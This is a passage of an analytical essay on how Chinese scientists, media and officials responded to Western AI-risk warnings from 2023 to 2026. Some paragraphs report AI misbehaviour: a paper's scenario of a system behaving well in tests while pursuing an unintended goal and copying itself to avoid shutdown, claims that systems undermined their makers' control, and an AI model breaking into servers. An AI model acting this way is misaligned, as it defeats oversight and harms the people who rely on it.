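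The argument for a pause also appeared in the Chinese press. On 12 May, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao published an interview by Shen (沈, 2023) with Yi Zeng, the Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who had signed the letter. Zeng said the six-month pause was necessary but too short to prepare properly.

The evidence is limited and skewed towards newspaper reports, because Weibo posts disappear and executives' private remarks go unreported. Some people in China very probably did call the letter a trick. But the documented objection in spring 2023 was that China needed to develop, and a person could hold that view without doubting the signatories' honesty.

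### The survey of 566 people

Two research centres in Beijing asked people what they thought of the letter. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, reports on an anonymous online questionnaire. By 4 April, six days after the letter reached the news, 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered it.

| Answer | Share | People |
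|---|---|---|
| For a pause of at least six months above GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| For a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Against a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would have no effect | 29.51% | 167 |

(The numbers of people follow from the percentages. The remaining 39 respondents are unaccounted for.)

The researchers add the two groups of supporters, which gives 33.04% for a pause and 30.57% against. One could just as well add the opponents to the doubters and find that 60% declined to back it. Even in a random sample of 566, the 95% margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, so a lead of two and a half points would mean very little.

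The sample was also not random. Respondents chose, within days, to answer a questionnaire about a technical controversy, and 92% of them already knew about giant AI models. They are not typical of China, or of the officials who would have had to approve a pause. The survey shows that informed Chinese opinion was divided, but the proportions could be quite different in a proper poll.

The authors also had a stake in the answer. Zeng, the first of the four, had just signed the letter and was affiliated with both centres. People who follow his work may have been more likely to see the questionnaire and to share his views. But he and his colleagues do not seem to have hidden unfavourable responses, since they published results in which his position had no majority, along with some rude remarks from respondents.

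A much larger share, 90.81%, wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance frameworks for every large model used in services to society. That included 143 of the 173 people who opposed the pause. The question was easy to agree with because it mentioned no drawbacks and each respondent could imagine a framework that suited them. The answers of people who worked on large models are stronger evidence, since a real framework would burden them. Of this group, which the percentages suggest was about 70 people, 45.71% opposed a pause and 81.43% supported mandatory frameworks. Most Chinese developers who opposed the pause were thus willing, at least in principle, to accept rules.

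The published results contain no question about the signatories' motives, so they cannot show how common the suspicion was. The closest evidence is a respondent comment that "calling for a pause is just a show" and that stopping for six months would change nothing, which is an accusation of insincerity but not of a plot against China. Others thought that stopping was impossible, that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, or that large models were overrated. Among supporters of a pause, one remark was that large models were dangerous as a tool of competition between countries. The researchers attribute this remark to 0.15% of participants, which would be less than one person.

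### Whether a scientist could carry the warning to the leadership

Distrust can keep people from heeding a warning even if no one makes a public accusation. Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer living in China, made this argument in late April 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI risk. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), he responded to Western optimists who had taken new Chinese AI guidelines as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. He thought the guidelines were public relations, or at most an attempt to protect social stability. He pointed out that a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without being willing to give up nuclear weapons.

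Lao Mein then imagined a scientist approaching a friend in the Politburo. The scientist would have to explain that a few fringe researchers in the United States wanted treaties limiting AI, while Americans were doing their best to cripple China's AI industry, and that he believed these researchers were acting in good faith. Lao Mein thought no scientist would say this, because "weird ideas" bring harsher penalties in China than in America, and because China wanted to win the race.

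The scientist in this story may not suspect the Americans himself, but he may expect that his friend will, and that he will look like a fool or worse for vouching for them. A warning can fail this way even if every scientist in the country privately agrees with it. Lao Mein reported that his colleagues did not dismiss AI risk. They found it interesting, said they would consider working on it if a company paid well, and went back to their tasks.

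Those who replied to Lao Mein disagreed with him. A Westerner who had done business in China wrote that most senior Chinese leaders were engineers, open to technical arguments about safety and complex systems, and able to plan over decades. He thought emotional appeals from Western intellectuals would fail, but an engineering argument might succeed. If so, a Chinese scientist could present the problem as his own, without mentioning the Americans. A Chinese reader who had left the country in 2015 replied that views in China varied widely. This reader's recent interview about AI safety in a Chinese magazine had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Another commenter complained that Lao Mein had given almost no evidence, and insisted that a government's regulation of nuclear power is some evidence of its attitude to nuclear arms.

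That last complaint is fair, and it also applies to most of the replies, which rest on personal experience. The Politburo's statement that same week provides some evidence. It called for attention to preventing AI's risks, so someone had evidently managed to raise the subject at the top, but it did not mention a treaty or a pause. Lao Mein was probably too pessimistic about the chances of a message about risk and roughly right about one that asked China to stop.

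### The calls to slow down in 2026

In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Hajdari (2026) cites in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. A cap at the level of the best existing system would now stop Chinese laboratories at nearly the same time as American ones, so Zhou's 2023 answer that a moratorium would not affect China no longer held.

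In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to help slow the industry. An OpenAI model had just broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hajdari does not report anyone in China calling the letter a ploy. Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down, and it had founded an AI organisation with 28 other countries that month.

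Amodei's essay, on 12 September, was received very differently. He argued that the whole industry had to slow down and that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, and he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

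In an editorial the next day, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and asserted that its "true agenda" was to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance, as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports. According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), the editorial writers believed that Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown only once the gap had widened. They pointed to his proposals on chips, the theft of model weights (the internal parameters that hold what a model has learned) and "distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a better one. The accusation also circulated in China. The Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), an article under the same headline, opens with the claim that the appeal had torn the disguise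 off some people in American technology.

Three Chinese specialists made the case in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, thought Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, argued that if the public believes AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", with more political weight and a higher valuation. Liu nevertheless said that long-term risks deserved to be taken seriously.

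Much of the four-step argument holds for this essay. Amodei runs one of the leading companies and wrote that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". Anthropic was also preparing for a possible stock-market listing, so Liu's point about valuations is plausible. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom the Global Times reporters quoted, complained instead that Amodei's case against open-source AI would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic.

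The conclusion is still doubtful, because a ploy needs concealment and Amodei stated his aim towards China openly. His position is also less contradictory than Xiang thought, since someone who fears both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead might well want to slow everybody, and China most of all. But he was asking for help from a country he had just described as a grave danger, and his published purpose gave China so little reason to agree that the editorial writers had no need to invent a hidden one.

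The Chinese government was more careful than the newspaper. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", but KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) does not quote him calling the warning a pretence. Stan reports that the commerce ministry described the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". KPBS instead links the ministry's complaints about an American monopoly to an advisory in which the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The ministry may therefore not have been talking about Amodei.

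Within three days of the proposal's publication, people in Beijing were attacking it as a plan to hold China back, while President Donald Trump had called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States. Because the two countries were almost level, each side could more easily imagine losing the lead through a pause.

Chinese officials were meanwhile also warning about AI. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, wanted China to move faster in building a system that would prevent and contain the security risks of AI. In an essay published the day after Amodei's, a top security official, apparently the same man, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation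 elsewhere. The Global Times editorial writers also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. None of them treated American self-interest as proof that the danger was imaginary.

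## Chinese scientists who signed the warnings

Some of China's best-known AI scientists signed the Western warnings in the spring of 2023, while Chinese executives were rejecting the pause. American organisations had drafted the first two warnings. By October two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were helping to convene the meeting that produced a third.

### Four texts and their Chinese signatories

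Yi Zeng was one of the most prominent Chinese supporters of the pause letter. He runs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile for a conference in Singapore, lists him as a member of China's national committee for AI governance. In his May 2023 interview with Shen (沈), he said that large models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He thought AI was as important a danger as climate change, and possibly more urgent.

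Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, also signed the letter, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three Chinese researchers. He was president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory that was among the first in China to build large language models. People had added false names to the letter, but Huang later spoke of it with approval, which is some evidence that his signature was real. In mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. That is hard to believe, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

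Less famous signatories signed for various reasons. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes one expert who thought AI would grow beyond human imagination within a couple of years. Another supported the letter's security concerns but did not agree with all of it. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, talked mostly about homework and assessment. Signing the pause letter is therefore poor evidence that someone feared extinction.

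The May extinction statement made that fear explicit. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as signatories. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, a college that the Party's General Office runs.

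The third text was far more detailed. It came from a meeting that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang called with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October. Yao had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and was a dean at Tsinghua. One purpose of the meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), was to prevent the worst outcomes from AI, including human extinction. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories of the statement. Four had posts in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and HongJiang Zhang, the chairman of BAAI.

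The Ditchley signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They recommended that:

- governments require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies;
- governments monitor large data centres, and independent auditors examine the developers of frontier models;
- governments define red lines, and developers immediately shut down any system that crosses one, along with all its copies;
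- developers of the most advanced models satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems will not cross those lines;
- leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The signatories published the statement in English and Chinese, and Tsinghua AIR, Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, put both versions on its website. The version for Chinese readers is slightly stronger, though the differences may be accidents of translation. AI "may" pose an existential risk in the English version but "will" (*jiang*) in the Chinese. Developers "should" satisfy regulators in the English, while in the Chinese they "must" prove their case to obtain approval.

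"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a paper by 24 experts, appeared the same month. Four of its authors worked in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, and two who did not sign at Ditchley, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi. Xue directs Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, and Gao is a political scientist at a law university in Shanghai. Both sat on an expert committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

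*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) appeared in its final version in *Science* in May 2024. It explains how people might lose control of AI. A developer trains a system by rewarding it for certain results, but the reward usually leaves out some of what the developer wants. The system may therefore learn an unintended goal, and may still behave well in tests. A capable system could then win people's trust, acquire money, and copy itself across servers to avoid being switched off. People might also lose control without any scheming by the AI, because competing companies and armies could hand decisions over to it and cut back on human checks. The paper warns that the outcome could include human extinction.

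An account this specific is much better evidence of concern about loss of control than an official's use of the word *anquan*, though an outsider can't tell which of the many authors wrote what. Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary, and all four Chinese authors kept their names on the paper.

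| | Post in 2023 | Link to the state | Signed or co-wrote in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua | Member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Ditchley; "Managing AI Risks" |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean at Tsinghua | Foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | Extinction statement; Ditchley; "Managing AI Risks" |
| Yi Zeng | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | National AI governance committee | Pause letter; extinction statement; Ditchley |
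| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua | Science ministry's AI governance committee | "Managing AI Risks" |
| Gao Qiqi | Dean at East China University of Political Science and Law | Science ministry's AI governance committee | "Managing AI Risks" |
| Huang Tiejun | Professor at Peking University | President of BAAI | Pause letter |
| HongJiang Zhang | Chairman of BAAI | BAAI is state-backed | Ditchley |

### From audience to speakers

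In securitization theory, Zeng and Huang were part of the audience for the pause letter, because they agreed with a threat that an American institute had declared. At Ditchley, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang became securitizing actors by helping to call the meeting and declare the threat. They also asked for measures that would bind China. Unlike the pause, a register of models or a quota for safety spending could have applied to Baidu as well as OpenAI.

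China already had a register of algorithms and a system of security reviews, but, as Concordia AI pointed out, officials weren't using them to deal with the dangers of frontier AI. The Chinese signatories were in effect asking their own government to do so. Officials couldn't easily dismiss a warning from China's own scientists as a foreign trick, as they might one from abroad. Yao, unlike the scientist Lao Mein imagined, did not have to vouch for any Americans.

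None of the signatories could make the decision, though. Xue, Gao and Zeng could reach officials through the governance committee, but it only advises. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang could choose research topics at the institutes they ran, but they could not make Alibaba register a model.

### Whether the concern was imported

Some of the Chinese scientists who signed the warnings had been writing about the risks of AI for years, which suggests that they signed out of more than politeness to their Western colleagues.

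In 2015 Huang published an essay about a "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental barrier to building one and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He thought such machines could work without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve themselves repeatedly. Huang was mostly hopeful, and imagined humanity merging into the superbrain's evolution. He admitted he might be too optimistic and that nobody yet knew whether people would meet "angels or devils". The essay is good evidence that he took superhuman AI seriously, but it is hardly a warning.

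Huang's 2021 paper with six colleagues, on technical countermeasures to the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), is closer to one. AGI is AI that could match people at most mental tasks. The paper lists three sources of danger: people cannot interpret the models, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a machine's "consciousness" may prove uncontrollable. It recommends understanding AI systems better, working on aligning and controlling them, and setting common standards for their design, data and training.

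The paper is also rather confused. In one passage the authors propose evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program through variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AGI human values. In the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and conclude that only a simulation of the whole human brain would work. They had evidently thought about the problem but had not produced much of a research programme.

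Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, expressed a different worry in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In a speech at Wuzhen, which hosts an annual internet conference, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when they were about as intelligent as humans. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was thinking of neural networks that fail unpredictably and of fraud with faked video. He was chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he had something to gain from such warnings.

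Chinese scientists had voiced concerns in 2015, 2021 and 2022, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have caused those concerns. The signatories meet the test of timing because some of them were interested in the danger before China's government could expect any diplomatic reward for raising it.

But much of the thinking came from abroad. Huang ended his 2015 essay with a line from the British mathematician Alan Turing that he had translated into Classical Chinese. The three dangers in the 2021 paper roughly match categories that Western researchers were already using. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, later proposed that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a 45-degree line on a graph. The American testing organisation METR had published a similar graph shortly before. The frequent talk of machine "consciousness" seems more local. Chinese writers sometimes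 use the word for what English-speaking researchers would call scheming, or a system's awareness of its own situation.

Where someone got a belief is weak evidence of how sincerely they hold it. Chinese scientists also learned most of their methods for building large models from foreign papers, and nobody doubts that they believe those methods work.

### How far the concern had spread

In its first report on AI safety in China, published in October 2023, Concordia AI described serious worry about advanced AI as an exception among leading Chinese experts in 2016. More academics took up the subject after the American model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but it was still too marginal for dedicated discussion at the country's two main AI conferences. In 2023 BAAI gave the subject a full day at its annual conference, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future*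 (2024).

The next edition, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted an average of six papers a month on frontier AI safety by Chinese scientists from April to October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following six months. Eleven research groups had a senior author with at least three such papers in about a year.

The growth was real, but the count includes work that does not imply fear of catastrophe, such as watermarking AI-generated text and detecting faked images. Concordia AI was also not a neutral observer, since it promotes work on AI safety and wants foreigners to take China's efforts seriously. It did report unwelcome findings, however. It described the experts who had agreed on limits for AI as a "small but influential group", and it found that leading Chinese laboratories had taken little action on frontier risks when they released new models.

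Money for safety research was also short. Several famous scientists were asking for a third of research budgets to go to it, but in January 2024 Sixth Tone reported that China had yet to make a major state investment in the field. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studies how AI models reach their decisions, estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't find enough funding. He also said his safety work might not help his career.

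### Reading expert statements in a one-party state

A Chinese expert who values his position will not openly contradict settled Party policy, and he may sometimes repeat the Party's message whether he believes it or not. But when the leadership has not settled on a policy, experts can speak fairly freely within loose limits, and what they say is some guide to what they think. In April 2023 the Politburo had mentioned AI's risks without saying how great it thought they were, so an expert could call AI dangerous without contradicting the Party. It was bolder to ask for a halt, as Zeng and Huang did.

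Silence is harder to interpret, because a scientist who says nothing about extinction may find the idea silly or may think it unwise to mention. Counting public statements therefore cannot show the balance of private opinion. It is more useful to ask how long scientists have been interested in the subject, how specific their claims are, and whom they are addressing.

Some signatories may have signed to gain prestige abroad rather than out of concern. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* accepts that some Chinese experts may comment on safety to place themselves among the world's farsighted thinkers, and finds this more likely the more recent and shallow their interest is. This seems a poor explanation for Yao, who already had the highest prize in his field, but it is more plausible for someone who had never mentioned the subject before 2023.

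The signatories also had more ordinary interests, since a rule that sent a third of AI research budgets to safety would have funded work at institutes like theirs. In late November, a month after Ditchley, Ya-Qin Zhang was calling for only 10% of capital to go to safety. He may have thought 10% more achievable, but the difference suggests that not every signatory was firmly committed to every number in the text. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but BAAI has not become a major producer of safety research.

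Officials probably knew about at least some of these statements, since senior scholars at Chinese state universities usually need permission to travel to a foreign conference. But even if officials cleared Yao's warning of an existential risk, it is still evidence of what he thought, provided that nobody told him to give it. It is also weak evidence that those officials found the warning tolerable.

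Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo made many of their statements about the danger in Chinese, on Chinese websites or in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. This suggests they were not trying to reassure foreigners. The strongest examples come from the Party's own venues. Gao Wen, a senior computer scientist who had lectured Xi and other top leaders on AI in 2018, wrote articles in November and December 2023 for two newspapers, one under the Central Party School and one under the Party's propaganda department. According to Concordia AI, he mentioned the risk that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for AGI, spoke about loss of control to delegates of China's top political advisory body.

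These articles and speeches could not have brought the scientists much prestige abroad, so they are better evidence of belief than anything the scientists signed in England. They are not proof, since a scientist can also seek status and research money at home, and a Party editor may like the idea of dangerous AI because it justifies stricter control of companies. Still, Gao Wen was telling officials, in newspapers they read, that AI might kill everyone, and he had little to gain by inventing that.

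The remaining objection, that the signatories represented only a few people, is correct. The same seven or eight prominent names recur throughout the 2023 documents. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence found that even among people who knew enough to answer a questionnaire about the pause letter, only a third wanted a pause. In China, though, a handful of people with access to the leadership can matter more than thousands without it, and several of these scientists had some access. As of the beginning of 2024, no policy showed that the leadership had taken their advice.

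The Chinese scientists' signatures are good evidence that some relevant people in China believed the warnings, but much weaker evidence that the people who could have ordered a remedy believed them too.

### The same people from 2024 to 2026

The Ditchley group continued to meet as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and held its second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and HongJiang Zhang signed again, and Xue and Huang joined them. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, also signed, as did company leaders and employees, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, who signed in a personal capacity.

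They wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day the scientists presented these red lines to senior Chinese officials, who, the organisers report, "expressed enthusiasm". That is the organisers' own description of officials they do not name, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. But the meeting shows that the scientists took the warning to officials in person, which Lao Mein had thought nobody would dare to do.

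A company chief's signature on the red lines could have been strong evidence of commitment, because his own models might cross them. But there is little sign that signing demanded much of him. Two months after the meeting, Concordia AI found that Zhipu's published safety work dealt with harmful, toxic or controversial content rather than the dangers the red lines covered.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed international agreements to prepare for emergencies. They also wanted research on how to verify a developer's or state's safety claims, a problem the pause letter's signatories had left unsolved. In July 2025 they met in Shanghai and wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They asked for red lines that an international body could help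 verify, and they again met Chinese officials. By then they were basing their warning partly on experiments, whereas in 2023 they had mostly argued from what future systems might do.

In October 2025 Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly surpass people at nearly all mental work. Under the statement, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) reported that the first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

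This demand went much further than the pause letter. An open-ended ban would stop Chinese laboratories from building the most powerful systems they might hope to build. The two men's support for it also suggests that they were not speaking for the state, which planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. But signing imposed no duty on anyone, and neither man could have enforced the ban at home.

Both returned for the fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing widespread harm to society from AI-driven attacks") gives the main warning, that within a year groups with limited technical ability could gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. The participants also discussed the misuse of biology. The subject had moved from AI escaping human control to people using it as a weapon. Rival governments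 can agree on this danger more easily because neither has to admit that its own laboratories are the threat.

Xue, a Chinese government adviser, kept to the older theme of existential risk. On 30 April he tried to persuade Americans of the existential risks of AI at a public meeting on Capitol Hill, which Senator Bernie Sanders had convened. Three years earlier, Americans had asked China to accept that this danger was real. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an English notice from Xue's institute, presents the event as a joint warning by American and Chinese scholars.

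## How Chinese officials spoke of AI danger

In their main statements on AI in 2023, China's leaders and diplomats spoke of "risk", and sometimes of human control, mostly in phrases the Party had been using for years. They did not repeat the Western warning that AI could cause human extinction. They may have accepted the warning and put it into their own vocabulary, accepted only part of it, or been worried about something else.

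### The leadership in April and May

The Politburo's meeting on 28 April was about the economy. The official English summary, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), has one sentence on AI in ten paragraphs, just after an instruction to build charging points for electric vehicles and renovate power grids. The leaders wanted China to attach importance to developing AGI, "fostering an enabling environment for innovation and remaining on high alert against risks". They did not name the risks. Elsewhere in the summary, the word refers to such things as the troubles of small banks and insurers.

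Foreign readers disagreed about what the sentence meant. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported that the leaders had made public their concerns about AGI, although it translated the last phrase more mildly, as "take risk prevention into account". Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, saw a new interest in building general AI, which earlier Chinese plans had rarely mentioned. The sentence appears among the instructions on industry, which supports Heide's reading. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, and the Politburo may have meant only that.

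A month later, on 30 May, Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, which coordinates the Party's security work. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), the commission wanted officials to "safeguard political security" and to improve the security governance of internet data and AI. The Party uses "political security" chiefly to mean the security of its own rule.

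The commission also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios" and for dangerous storms. In the Chinese text of the summary, this passage concerns national security in general, and AI does not appear until two paragraphs later. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on the same day, but the commission is very unlikely to have been replying to it, because the commission met in the afternoon in Beijing, when it was still the middle of the night in America. The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) covered the two events together, so readers could easily have connected them.

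The official newspaper Beijing Youth Daily, as quoted in Macau Daily Times (2023), reported that the meeting reinforced the need to assess potential risks, take precautions, and "ensure the safety, reliability and ability to control AI". Xi had used almost the same words about AI at a Politburo study session in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

### Two Chinese speakers at the Security Council

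Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, said much more about the dangers when the Security Council debated AI on 18 July. He set out five principles, according to the English record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). Under the second, "safety and controllability", he wanted governments to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill people autonomously. He said people had to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", and that leading companies should avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. He also compared badly governed AI to a wild horse running away from its owners.

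In the Chinese record of the meeting, Zhang spoke of a *tingzhi jian*, a stop button, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* quotes him the same way. The translation "pause button" echoes the pause letter only by accident. Zhang wanted people to be able to stop an AI system in an emergency, but did not ask anyone to stop training one.

The Chinese text of Zhang's speech contains neither *shikong* ("loss of control") nor *miejue* ("extinction"). He said that "risks" must not get beyond human control, and his next clause was about autonomous weapons. Concordia AI concluded that his remarks suggested "awareness and concern about extreme AI risks" in the Chinese government. His mentions of the stop button and the wild horse make that a reasonable reading, though he never described how an AI system might escape its makers.

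He gave at least as much attention to other matters. He worried about privacy, false information, inequality, jobs and terrorists' use of AI. He wanted developing countries to have equal access to the technology, and each country to govern AI according to its own conditions. He also accused "certain developed countries" of seeking "technological hegemony" by obstructing other countries' development of technology, plainly a reference to American export controls.

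Yi Zeng, who had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, spoke at the same meeting as an invited expert. He said that, in his "personal view", both near-term and long-term AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction". In the near term, he said, AI might exploit human weaknesses, and nobody had found a way to protect people from that. He thought such a system would not know what humans, life and death were, since existing AI processed information without understanding it. In the long term, he said, people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades. He suggested that the Security Council set up a working group on both near-term and long-term dangers.

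Zeng, a Chinese government adviser, warned the Security Council of extinction. Zhang, China's ambassador, thanked him for his insights but neither endorsed nor contradicted the warning.

Zhang's omission looks less unusual beside the other speeches. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, did mention "catastrophic and existential risks", attributing the warning to AI's creators. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister wanted a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. But Brazil's delegate warned against "overly" securitizing AI by concentrating discussion in the Security Council, and Russia's delegate considered a general link between AI and threats to peace contrived. The American representative listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses. He did not mention extinction or the possibility of people losing control of AI, so China's ambassador came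 closer to the Western scientists' warnings that day than the American government did.

### What the spokesmen said

On 13 July a reporter asked Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesman, about remarks by Elon Musk. CGTN (2023), a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes Wang as favouring "a people-centered and 'AI for good' approach". He said China was ready for more exchanges on "AI security governance" and wanted a broad international mechanism and widely accepted standards, but he did not name any danger.

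Wang's offer was a stock phrase. Five days later, Zhang cited nearly the same sentence from the concept paper for China's Global Security Initiative, a general statement of Xi's views on international security. According to *The importance of artificial intelligence* (Ma, 2023), the foreign ministry had published the concept paper in February, calling for stronger international governance of AI to prevent potential security risks. Because the sentence was older than the pause letter, Chinese diplomats could not have invented it to exploit the Western warnings, and Wang's use of it in July is no evidence that those warnings had changed anyone's mind.

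China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used equally general language in October. In its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a spokesperson said AI brought major opportunities and "hard-to-predict risks and challenges".

The defence ministry spoke of human control for a narrower purpose. On 30 November a reporter asked its spokesman, Wu Qian, about a possible agreement with the United States to limit military AI. According to the ministry's transcript, he called on all countries, especially the large ones, to be cautious and to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control for ever. He wanted to prevent their misuse, abuse and malicious use. He was concerned that a weapon might act without a soldier's decision, and a government can agree to prevent that without believing that AI endangers humanity.

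The table records what each speaker or body said about AI itself. It includes Zeng for comparison, although he did not speak for the government.

| 2023 | Extinction | Loss of control | Misuse | Social stability | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo, 28 April | No | No | No | No | Yes, the first point made |
| National Security Commission, 30 May | No | No | No | Political security, in the same sentence as AI | Only in a general line on development and security |
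| Wang Wenbin, 13 July | No | No | No | No | Yes, briefly |
| Zhang Jun, 18 July | No | In other words: risks "beyond human control", a stop button | Yes, by terrorists and armies | False information, inequality, jobs | Yes, at length |
| Yi Zeng, 18 July (personal view) | Yes | Superintelligence with no reason to protect people | Yes, in weapons and disinformation | No | Yes, the UN's development goals |
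| Wu Qian, 30 November | No | Only of weapons | Yes | No | No |

At home, officials also spoke enthusiastically about AI. At a Beijing conference that summer, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, suggested that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

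### "Controllable" and "bottom-line thinking"

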